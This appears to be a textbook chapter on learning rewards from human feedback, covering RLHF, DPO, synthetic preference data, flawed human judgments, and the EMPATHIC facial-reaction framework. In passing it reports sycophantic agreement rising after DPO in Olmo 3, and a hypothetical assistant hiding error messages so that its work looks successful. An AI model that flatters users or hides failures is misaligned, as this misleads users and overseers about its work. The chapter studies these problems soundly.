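A good answer to a question is also easier to recognise than to define. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used comparisons to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into a more helpful one called InstructGPT. The general approach, in which people's judgments train a reward model, which then trains the policy, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

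Training had three stages. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss, as in the 2017 work, but it gave each answer a single score instead of adding up scores for individual steps. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

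That last stage included a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first stage:

score = reward − λ × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers that the old model tended to write. Its scores are unreliable on very different text, so a policy that maximizes them can end up producing text far from anything a person would like.

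Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not merely learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it.

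Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed OpenAI's instructions and judged answers to other people's prompts without knowing what those people needed the answers for. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

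### A reward function inside the policy

RLHF involves training two large models and running a temperamental reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the penalized score above. For any reward function r, mathematicians already knew which policy has the highest average score:

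new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r / λ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards:

r = λ × log(new probability / old probability) + λ × log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The formula for the person's choice then contains only the policy's probabilities and the old model's. The program can put this formula into the cross-entropy loss and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices.

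Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. People prefer the first one 88 per cent of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 means a reward gap of 2. The old model writes the first answer 20 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the best policy writes it 65 per cent of the time. Someone who had only the two models could recover the gap by subtracting the logarithm of 0.35/0.80, which is −0.82, from the logarithm of 0.65/0.20, which is 1.18, to get 2.

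DPO therefore still infers a reward function and assumes that people choose by the noisy-choice rule. Comparing answers to the same prompt determines the reward only up to a constant for that prompt, so it can't show whether a good poem written for one prompt is worth more than a good recipe written for another. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the standard RLHF algorithm, and matched or beat that algorithm on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

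### Where the preferences come from now

Preference data is now one of several kinds of data used to train language models, and much of it no longer comes from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that developers trained two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, first to imitate good answers, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The last stage needs no preferences. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

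For 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage, a 32-billion-parameter language model wrote the "preferred" answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the "rejected" one. The developers labeled these answers without comparing them, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, reports that the two sources of pairs brought different improvements and worked best together, and that a sharp contrast between the two answers was critical. The raw pairs also had a length bias. Controlling for length lowered benchmark scores after DPO but gave a better model after the final stage.

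The DPO formula treats a pair made in this way exactly like a person's choice, but the pair reflects only a rule of thumb about model size or a GPT model's estimate of what people like. The difference affects behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with whatever the user says) more than doubled after DPO. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of it than training on the size-based pairs alone.

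Using a language model as the judge costs little and avoids fatigue, so datasets can be far larger. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. Finding out what people want still requires asking some people, and their answers need to mean what the formula assumes they mean.

### What an answer has to mean

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* states the standard assumption that each answer to a prompt has a fixed but unknown human-preference reward. A person's choices reveal that reward only if the person pays attention, sees enough to judge, understands the question as the researcher meant it, and applies one stable set of preferences according to the noisy-choice rule. The 10 per cent allowance from 2017 deals with lapses of attention, but the other requirements are harder to meet.

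Lang and colleagues studied what happens when people can't see everything they are judging. In their example, a software assistant installs a program and hides the error messages. The user sees a clean screen, thinks the installation probably went well, and approves. Lang and colleagues assume that people form a belief about what happened, then apply the noisy-choice rule to the return they *expect*. They prove that if what the person sees depends only on what happened and not on chance, ordinary RLHF learns how good the behaviour looks instead of how good it is.

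The same thing can happen in Robotaxi. Suppose that in one clip the taxi passes behind a building, hits a parked car there, and comes out to pick up a passenger. The true sum is 1, but a viewer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden collision with a parked car estimates it at 5.5. In a second clip, the taxi hits a roadblock in plain view and picks up a passenger, for a sum of 5. With β = 0.5, the viewer picks the first clip 56 per cent of the time. Asking a thousand more viewers with the same belief makes the learner more certain, wrongly, that the first clip is better.

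If the learner knows what people believe about the hidden parts, it can sometimes correct for this and recover the returns. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases the answers leave an ambiguity that no amount of data removes. People's beliefs are also hard to know. Inverse reinforcement learning has trouble separating wants from beliefs, and asking people directly doesn't solve that problem.

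People may also answer without having a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, many people gave essentially random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Others make up a preference on the spot, which then depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two datasets used for RLHF. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so collecting more answers of the same kind would not average it out.

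That effect is large, but it concerns contested judgments about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably do reflect stable preferences. Their consistency checks also can't detect when annotators interpret the same question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be perfectly consistent.

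People who are consistent and understand the question may still want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that even experts disagreed when rating the safety of AI responses, because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings can't reconcile.

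A standard reward model pools everybody's answers, so it can mistake strong disagreement for near-indifference. Suppose six in ten annotators think hitting a parked car is worse than hitting a roadblock by 4 points, and the other four think the reverse, also by 4. With β = 0.5, the roadblock clip wins 58 per cent of the comparisons. A learner that assumes one shared reward function then estimates that hitting the parked car is worse by only about 0.6 points.

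The answers alone may not show that this has happened. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Two contractors would agree at about that rate if they all wanted the same thing and each picked the better answer 84 per cent of the time. They would also agree at that rate if nobody made mistakes, but 84 per cent of them wanted one thing and 16 per cent the opposite. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show the same pair to several people, and to the same person more than once. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons.

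## Learning from how people react: the EMPATHIC framework

Each comparison takes a few seconds of someone's attention, which usually has to be paid for. Cui and colleagues wanted to use reactions that people have anyway, which they call *implicit human feedback*. They point out that people scowl at robot vacuums, raise their eyebrows at cruise control and tell off automatic doors, often without meaning to teach the machine anything. A machine that could read these reactions could learn what people want from it without giving them anything extra to do.

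Cui and colleagues propose using implicit feedback, such as a wince, in addition to other kinds of evidence. They expect that it will typically carry less information than an answer or a demonstration in the same amount of time, and that it may be harder to interpret. Another drawback is that a camera has to record the person's face. They warn that people could misuse the method by secretly recording reactions to adverts or political messages to make those messages more persuasive.

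In its general form, the problem involves a person who watches an agent act and whose reward function the agent can't observe. A camera or microphone picks up the person's reactions, which come whenever the person reacts and not once per time step. The link from reward function to reaction is a probability:

P(reaction | trajectory, person's reward function)

This is the human model again. The agent aims to maximize return under the person's reward function. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, only the reward function is hidden from the agent, but there the person is a fellow player who gains by teaching, while here the person may just be watching.

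Nobody has a formula for this probability as simple as the noisy-choice rule. A wince can come a second or two after a crash, or before it if the watcher sees it coming. Some expressions last less than half a second, and software trained on exaggerated or acted faces can miss them. The person may also be reacting to something else in the room. Cui and colleagues therefore learned the link from recordings in the first of EMPATHIC's two stages. In the second, an agent uses the results of the first stage to work out a new person's reward function.

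### Earlier systems that read faces

Other researchers had already used facial expressions to train machines. In 2007, for example, Joost Broekens used them to speed up a robot's learning. He gave the expressions fixed numerical values and added these to the reward the robot already received from its task. Nine stickers on the person's face helped the software recognize the expressions.

In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a machine learned for itself how to value a user's facial expressions. In the test, inspired by prosthetic arms, a simulated hand had to choose the grip a user wanted for an object and then move forward to grasp it. The user could push a button that gave a penalty of 5 and sent the hand back to the start. The learning program received only 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth as input, with no information about the object or the grip. From the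 button pushes, it learned which expressions tended to come before a penalty, and eventually it kept changing grips until the user's expression indicated that it should move forward.

When every attempt involved a new object, the user pushed the button an average of 137.4 times over 15 attempts with the face-reading program, compared with 623.6 times with a program that couldn't see the face. This gap somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the other program had to learn about each object separately and never encountered the same one twice. With only two grips to choose from, the other program did better. All the data came from one well-trained user, whom Veeriah and colleagues had asked to be as expressive as possible. The face-reading program also never learned which grip went with which object, so it would have had no way to tell which grip was right if the user had looked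 away.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, went back to giving each expression a fixed value. They built on TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone in which a person presses buttons to reward or punish an agent, and the agent learns to predict which actions will earn approval. In a demonstration with a toy car in a maze, they replaced the buttons with a camera. Software classified the watcher's expression, and the car treated "happy" as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and the car learned to get through the maze anyway. But the method also uses the task's own reward, and relies on it increasingly as training goes on, so the car didn't depend on the face alone.

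The rest of their experiments used simulated people. Simply adding a person's feedback to the task reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but the benefit disappeared when most of the feedback came a step or two late.

The largest of these studies took place in a science museum in Amsterdam. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 and kept the data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a version of Super Mario, pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers told about half of them that their facial expressions would also train the character, but only the keys did, because reading faces live in a museum was too difficult. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard of how well their family's or friends' characters were doing.

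Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to look at two seconds of video around each keypress and tell which key the visitor had pressed. They tested it on people it had never seen:

| Visitors' situation | Keypresses the network identified correctly |
|---|---|
| No leaderboard, not told to use their faces | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use their faces | 78% |

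Random guessing got about 50 per cent. The researchers then retrained the characters offline, using the network's guesses in place of the keypresses. The last group was the only one in which this worked much better than training on random feedback. The characters in that group reached about 10 game points, compared with about 20 for characters trained on the real keypresses reduced to good or bad. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100.

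Cui and colleagues believe theirs was the first attempt to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react. In *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, including the one in the museum, in which researchers explicitly asked people to teach with their faces. Only about half the museum visitors were asked to do so, but all of them knew they were teaching, and their keypresses marked the exact moments for the network to analyse. The 66 per cent figure comes from the visitors with the least reason to perform for the camera, so it is the best guide to how readable an ordinary face might be. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, draws the same distinction and describes the facial gestures in EMPATHIC as "without clear intention".

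### Stage one: paying people to care about a taxi

To learn what facial reactions mean, a researcher needs recordings of people whose reward function is already known. Reward functions are usually what researchers in this field are trying to infer, so Cui and colleagues chose one themselves and paid people according to it.

Each of the 17 participants received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a Robotaxi for each of three drives. They then earned or lost a dollar for every point of the taxi's reward. The researchers added or removed chips after each drive, and at the end participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. Participants also chose which taxi to lease. The choice affected only the taxi's appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make people care more about how well the taxi did. The researchers told participants that their reactions were being recorded "for research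 purposes", but not how the recordings would be used.

The taxi picked a kind of object at random (passengers, roadblocks or parked cars), drove to one, and then picked again, because perfect driving would have provoked few negative reactions. The researchers also gave it a 10 per cent chance at each step of picking again early, which they hoped would surprise people. It drove to each kind equally often, and the rewards for the three kinds summed to zero (6 − 1 − 5), so it would roughly break even over a long drive.

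Paying people makes it likely, but not certain, that they want the taxi to do well. Someone might enjoy watching a crash more than they mind losing a dollar. The participants were also a narrow group. Most were computer science students, their average age was 20, and 13 of the 17 had studied AI but not worked in it. Cui and colleagues caution that a network trained on such data may work less well for people unlike the participants, and expect training on a particular user to help.

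The participants also sat in an isolated room, focused on the taxi, whereas someone living with a robot would mostly be looking at other things. Later researchers have tried more realistic settings, such as the one with a failing medical robot in *RFM-HRI* (2026).

### What the faces showed

Before training anything, six of the researchers tried to do the network's job themselves. Each watched a shortened recording of one drive from each of the 17 participants, with the game playing alongside. Coloured blocks hid which object was which, and the researcher had to rank the three colours by reward from the participant's reactions. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares two rankings pair by pair:

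τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

Three objects make three pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, one that swaps only the two hazards scores 1/3, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

The six researchers who had designed the experiment averaged 0.21, or about 60 per cent of the pairs right. The best averaged 0.57, or about 78 per cent, and one did slightly worse than guessing. Only the best score was statistically significant after correcting for the number of people tested. So the faces do contain information about the rewards, but most of the researchers had trouble reading it.

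The researchers listed seven gestures that had helped them: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two of them then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked when each gesture started and stopped.

Smiles were a large share of the gestures, but they weren't strongly associated with either good or bad events. A taxi that counted every happy face as +1, as the toy car in the maze did, would have learned little from these people, or the wrong thing. Cui and colleagues accept that the weak association could be specific to their experiment, though it agrees with earlier research showing that people also smile when they are frustrated.

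Frowns and nods were more useful. Frowns tended to start about a second and a half after something bad happened, and nods about as long after something good. But the timing of gestures was very similar after a roadblock and after a parked car, so it was hard to tell from a single gesture whether the watcher had just lost $1 or $5.

### From video to a reward

The researchers tried to train a network from scratch to read faces, but they had video from only 51 drives, which is very little for this task, and the network failed to learn. So they used OpenFace, an open-source program that other researchers had already trained on faces. For each of the 30 frames in a second of video, OpenFace estimates the head's position and the activity of *facial action units*, the small muscle movements that make up an expression, such as lowering the brows or pulling up the corners of the lips.

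The researchers subtracted a running average from the head positions so that the network would respond to how a person moved rather than where they were sitting. Nods and shakes are repeated movements, so the researchers also applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a movement down into frequencies, to the last 50 frames. Finally, they merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement.

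From 13 of these merged frames, a small neural network estimates the probabilities that the taxi has just earned +6, −1 or −5. This is the *reaction mapping*. The researchers trained it only on moments when the taxi had driven onto something, by minimizing a loss with three parts:

loss = error on the reward + 2 × error on good versus bad + error on the gestures

The error on the reward is the cross-entropy loss from preference learning. The good-versus-bad part treats the two hazards as one category, so mistaking a crash for a passenger increases the loss more than mistaking one kind of crash for the other. The last part trains the network to predict which gestures the researchers had marked by hand, which helps it learn useful patterns from so little data. The trained network doesn't need hand-marked gestures.

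The researchers tried many settings at random and kept those that worked best on drives left out of training. Reactions could start up to 2.8 seconds before an event, presumably because people saw it coming. But in the best settings the 13 frames started at the event, so the network makes little use of anticipation. It also can't produce an output until the reaction is over.

The network gets no information about the taxi, the map or the object. In the training drives, the kind of object completely determined the reward, so a network given the object could have predicted the reward without using the face. It would also have been useless for any task without taxis. Without this context, though, the network can't distinguish a laugh at a crash from the same laugh at a passenger.

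EMPATHIC lets researchers choose a different signal, training task or way of giving people a stake in the result. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses brain signals to train a simulated robot arm. Researchers can also change what the network predicts, although Cui and colleagues had no success with other task statistics, such as advantage.

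### Stage two: working out a new reward function

In the second stage, the agent doesn't know the person's reward function and uses the trained network to infer it. The taxi starts with the same six candidate reward functions as the observer in the first example, which Cui and colleagues call *rankings*. It knows what it has just driven onto, and it updates its belief in each ranking after every event:

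new belief in a ranking ∝ old belief × network's probability for the reward that this ranking gives the object

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the taxi drives onto a roadblock and the network gives −1 a probability of 0.45, the taxi multiplies its belief in every ranking where roadblocks are worth −1 by 0.45. After multiplying, it rescales the six beliefs so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the taxi drives onto one object of each kind, and the network gives these probabilities for the watcher's three reactions (the numbers are invented):

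| The taxi drives onto | +6 | −1 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Roadblock | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Parked car | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The network is unsure about all three. In particular, it can barely tell −1 from −5 in the reaction to the roadblock. If all six rankings start with the same probability, the taxi only has to multiply one number from each row:

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product | Belief |
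|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −5 | 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.101 | 0.42 |
| 6 | −5 | −1 | 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.053 | 0.22 |
| −5 | −1 | 6 | 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.034 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 6 | −5 | 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.018 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 6 | −1 | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.018 | 0.07 |
| −1 | −5 | 6 | 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.018 | 0.07 |

The true ranking is now the most probable, at 0.42, followed by the one that swaps the two hazards, at 0.22. The probability that passengers are best is 0.64. If the taxi detects the same three reactions again, the probability of the true ranking rises to 0.68, and after five rounds it reaches 0.96. Many weak readings from a single drive can therefore give a confident answer.

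That works only if the network's mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose this watcher always pulls a worse face at roadblocks than at parked cars, perhaps because roadblocks are more annoying, so the last two rows of the network's probabilities swap. The swapped ranking then gets 0.42 after the first round and 0.96 after the fifth, so the taxi ends up as confident as before, but in the wrong ranking.

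Bayes' rule normally needs the probability of a reaction given the reward, but the update uses the network's estimate of the probability of the reward given the reaction. The two are interchangeable here if all three rewards were equally common in the training videos. If most of the training events had been passengers, for instance, the network would be biased towards +6 whatever the reaction. This should be a minor problem, since the taxi in stage one went after each kind of object equally often.

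Cui and colleagues also tested what happens when the taxi starts with a strong belief. They tried six sets of starting beliefs on recorded reactions, and in four of them the taxi recovered the true ranking once it had seen enough events. The hardest starting point to recover from was a 90 per cent belief in the ranking that swaps the two hazards, which makes sense because people reacted similarly to both. They recommend giving every ranking the same probability at the start unless there is a good reason not to.

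### Familiar faces

The first test used recorded reactions. The researchers trained the network on two of each participant's three drives and set aside the other. For each drive set aside, they used the network's outputs to update the six beliefs and compared the most probable ranking with the true one. They trained the network four times and averaged the results because training is partly random.

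The rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024), meaning that guessing would do at least this well about 0.24% of the time. Without the hand-marked gestures, the p-value was 0.0207, so the gestures helped but weren't essential. In a separate check on the drives that the six researchers had ranked by eye, the network mostly did well on the participants they had found easy to read and badly on those they had found hard.

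But the network's training data already included each participant's reactions to two drives. The result therefore shows that the network can interpret further reactions from the same person during the same task, but not that it can interpret a stranger's. A taxi would need to do that unless each new user went through a training session first.

### Live sessions with new people

The second test did use new people. The researchers trained one network on everything they had recorded and let it control a taxi live, for one drive per person. As the person reacted, the system updated the probability of each ranking and planned the taxi's route using the most probable one. If parked cars were worth 6 in that ranking, the taxi would drive into them until the person's facial reactions made a different value more probable.

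The pandemic had begun by then, so the researchers recruited ten friends and ran the sessions in their own homes. They didn't pay these watchers, so only goodwill gave the watchers a reason to care how well the taxi did. They also didn't give them a practice drive, which left them less chance to learn how the game worked. The researchers suspect that both changes made the results worse. But friends may be more willing than strangers to care about the taxi's performance.

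The taxi finished with a positive return in nine of the ten sessions, and in eight it did significantly better than a taxi driving at random. In seven sessions, the most probable ranking at the end was one that leads to optimal driving. The probability had become firmly concentrated on rankings that put passengers first in only three. So the taxi often drove well while its estimate of what the person wanted was still quite uncertain.

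This is possible because good driving in Robotaxi mostly means picking up passengers and avoiding everything else. A taxi that ranks the two hazards in the wrong order will still score well, since it rarely has to choose between them. The mistake is also hard to correct, because once the taxi ranks passengers highest, it avoids both hazards and the watcher has few crashes to react to. The careful driver in inverse reinforcement learning never hit anything, which also left it unclear which hazard was worse. Here the watcher has seen some crashes by the time the taxi learns to avoid them, but reacts to both kinds with nearly the same facial expressions.

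Ten informal sessions are too few to estimate how often the method would work. Still, the live test is better evidence than the recorded one that an agent can learn from facial reactions, because it used people the network had not been trained on and who had no money at stake.

### From taxis to tin cans

The last test used a different task. Fourteen of the original participants had also watched a robot arm sort rubbish, earning $2 for each aluminium can it put in the recycling bin and losing $1 for anything else. Each participant watched seven of eight pre-programmed trajectories, all less than 20 seconds long. In some, the robot put nothing in the bin.

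The taxi network didn't fit this task neatly. In Robotaxi, people react to an event that happens in a single step. The robot arm receives a new command every 25 milliseconds, but people react to longer events, such as the robot reaching for the wrong thing or dropping the right thing in the bin. These events take far longer than the window the network had learned to use. The researchers therefore dropped the three-way prediction and kept only the good-versus-bad output. They averaged it over each trajectory and then over all the participants who had watched that trajectory, which gave each one a single "positivity score".

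The ranking of the eight trajectories by this score agreed fairly well with their ranking by actual return (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). Scores ranged from 0.045, for a trajectory involving a white box, to 0.163, for one involving a red bottle and then a can. A network trained only on people's reactions to a simulated taxi had therefore learned something that also applied when people watched a real robot do a different job.

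This test was easier than the taxi in one respect, because the network only had to judge how positive people looked, not tell a small loss from a large one. The faces were also familiar, and the participants again had money at stake. Most importantly, the score of 0.70 comes from pooling 14 people's reactions, which reduces the effect of an occasional smile at the wrong moment, while a robot in somebody's kitchen would usually have only one person's face to learn from.

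## Whether one formula covers choices, comparisons and faces

So far each signal has had its own method. Jeon and colleagues argue that much of the difference between these methods is superficial. In their view, which they call *reward-rational choice*, a person who gives almost any kind of signal is picking one option from a set, and tends to pick options that lead to more reward.

### One rule, different options

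To use this idea, an observer has to specify the *option set*, which is everything the person could have done, including what they did. The observer also has to specify a *grounding function*, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. This mapping is needed because a reward function can score only trajectories, and an option may be a shove or a sentence. Some options stand for many trajectories. "Avoid the roadblocks", for instance, could stand for every route that avoids them, all equally likely.

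With these two things in place, the noisy-choice rule gives the probability of each signal. Here R is the total reward of a trajectory:

| Signal | Option set | Each option stands for | Probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route the person could drive | That route | exp(β × R(route)) / sum of exp(β × R) over all routes |
| Comparison | Clips A and B | That clip | exp(β × R(A)) / (exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))) |
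| Correction | Every push the person could give | The agent's planned path, bent by the push | exp(β × R(bent path)) / sum of exp(β × R) over the paths for all pushes |

The first row is Ziebart's formula for routes with β restored, and the second is the Bradley-Terry model. If β is extremely large, the first row becomes a list of inequalities like Ng and Russell's, because the person's route must then be at least as good as every other route. Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning are therefore the same inference with different option sets.

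In the third row, a person corrects a robot while it is moving, perhaps by pushing its arm away from the edge of a table. Jeon and colleagues assume the push stands for the robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point but with the same start and end.

The roadblock example illustrates all three rows. Its routes are the crash, the four-step detour and the six-step detour, with returns of 4.70, 5.14 and 4.64. With β = 1, somebody comparing clips of the crash and the shorter detour picks the detour with probability 0.61. A driver who can take any of the three routes takes the shorter detour with probability 0.44. Suppose instead that the taxi is driving itself into the roadblock, and a rider can leave it alone, tug the wheel left for the shorter detour or tug it right for the longer one. The rider also tugs left with probability 0.44, because the three options stand for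 the same three routes. One tug is then as informative as a whole drive, as long as the observer is right about where each tug would have led.

The rule also covers signals that don't look like choices. It treats switching a robot off as choosing that the robot stay where it is, and doing nothing as choosing whatever the robot was about to do. If a taxi is one step from a parked car and nothing else is nearby, a person with the true reward function and β = 0.5 switches it off with a probability of 0.92. Somebody who valued parked cars at 6 would do so with a probability of 0.05. Seeing the person switch the taxi off therefore multiplies the odds of the true reward function against the other one by about 20.

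Some of this unity comes from rewriting older methods. One earlier method infers preferences from the state of a room, so an untouched carpet suggests that people avoid walking on it. It adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of past events that could have left the room in that state. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those sequences and then apply the exponential, which gives different numbers. They also mention a version of the rule that scores single actions by their expected return. Because of label bias, this version can disagree with the one that scores whole routes.

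A more basic worry is that almost any behaviour can count as a noisy choice if the observer is free to make up the options and what they stand for. The formula makes a testable prediction only once someone has fixed both.

### When the observer has the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the observer assumes the wrong set of options. In their example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive pack with fewer peanuts in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

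Freedman and colleagues simulated errors about a person's options on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among the options they really had, and a robot inferred the rewards from that route while assuming a different set of options. Freedman and colleagues then compared how the robot performed with how it would have performed using the right set.

Many of the errors were harmless, and the median loss was zero in every category Freedman and colleagues tested. If the best route was in both the real and assumed sets of options, a robot that assumed too few options became overconfident and one that assumed too many became underconfident, but the two errors had exactly opposite effects on return. The researchers prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each error is as likely as its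 reverse.

The large losses came when the robot assumed the person had a better option that they didn't have and also overlooked some of their real ones. The average loss was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the robot made only the first mistake, the average loss was 0.23. With both mistakes, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants.

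This is easy to reproduce in Robotaxi. A driver has a roadblock ahead and a parked car on the left, can't turn right, and sensibly hits the roadblock. An observer with the right option set and β = 0.5 raises the probability of the true reward function from 0.17 to 0.29. A second observer has an out-of-date map that shows a passenger on the left and an empty square on the right. This observer lowers the probability of the true reward function to 0.01 and is 81 per cent sure that the driver likes roadblocks best.

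Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set, since that makes the worst kind of error less likely. The advice is sensible on average, but it wouldn't have helped here. An observer who knows about the parked car, but thinks the right turn was open and led to a passenger, has listed every real option plus one that wasn't available, and is 97 per cent sure that the driver likes roadblocks best.

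Small errors can matter too. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that finished at the goal square, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot assumed the person had also considered one route that avoided the lava and finished somewhere else, and this gave it badly wrong beliefs about the rewards.

### What a frown could stand for

The map and the controls limit a demonstrator's options, but there is no obvious set of options for facial expressions. The set could be every expression the person's muscles can make, or frowning and not frowning, or a frown, a smile and a blank look. Each set gives different probabilities, and the task gives no reason to prefer one.

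Jeon and colleagues list ten kinds of feedback with their options and groundings, and facial expressions aren't among them. The closest is reward and punishment, where a person marks what the robot did as good or bad. They cite evidence that people give these marks according to how well the robot does compared with what they expected. So they let a good mark stand for the robot's actual trajectory and a bad mark for the trajectory the person *expected*. If a frown works in the same way, it stands for what the watcher thought would happen:

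P(frown) = exp(β × R(expected)) / (exp(β × R(expected)) + exp(β × R(actual)))

Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and β = 0.5. A watcher who expected the taxi to reach an empty square frowns with probability 0.62, while one who expected it to hit a parked car frowns with probability 0.12. To learn anything from the frown, the observer has to know what the watcher expected, which a camera can't record.

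The formula has a worse problem with uneventful moments. If the taxi drives along an empty street, as expected, the two rewards are equal, so the probability of a frown is one half. That is reasonable for a person who has to press one of two buttons, but people don't frown half the time when nothing happens. Adding a blank look as a third option would help only if somebody could say which trajectory it stands for.

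These difficulties arise because choices and facial reactions are produced differently. A driver turns the wheel to get somewhere, and a person presses the off switch to stop the robot. Even the untouched carpet results from people choosing where to walk. The noisy-choice rule fits these cases because the person wants what the option leads to. A wince at a crash is caused by the crash, and the person isn't trying to get anything by wincing.

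This argument isn't decisive, because some psychologists, whose research Cui and colleagues cite, think people use facial expressions to influence others. On this view, a frown would have alternatives and a purpose, and it would stand for the trajectory the frowner hoped somebody else would follow next. But nobody had told the people in the EMPATHIC study that the taxi could respond to their faces, so it would be hard to say what they were trying to get it to do.

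Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't fit every type of feedback, and an involuntary wince looks like a good candidate for an exception. A wince still fits Bayes' rule, which needs some probability of the signal given the reward function but doesn't require the signal to be a choice. Bayes' rule unifies the types of feedback much more weakly, though, because it leaves open what that probability is, which is the hard part.

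### From the face back to the reward

EMPATHIC uses a network to predict the reward from the signal, without specifying that probability. The noisy-choice rule works in the opposite direction, from the reward to the signal.

Cui and colleagues had a practical reason to model from reaction to reward, though it may not have been their motive. The network takes in 13 merged frames, which together contain 1,157 measurements of the face and head. A model from reward to reaction would need a probability for every combination of those measurements, while the network estimates only three probabilities. The network also needs no option set or grounding.

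To use the network's output in Bayes' rule, though, they had to turn it around. They write *x* for the reaction, *q* for the event and *m* for the reward ranking. The laws of probability give

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(x | m) × P(m)

They take the first factor on the right from the network, and the last one is the prior. The remaining factor, P(x | m), is the probability of the reaction under a given ranking before anybody knows what the taxi has driven onto. They set it equal to P(x), which is the same for every ranking, so it drops out and leaves the update that the taxi uses. They justify this in one line, saying that the reaction and the ranking are conditionally independent because the person observes the reward.

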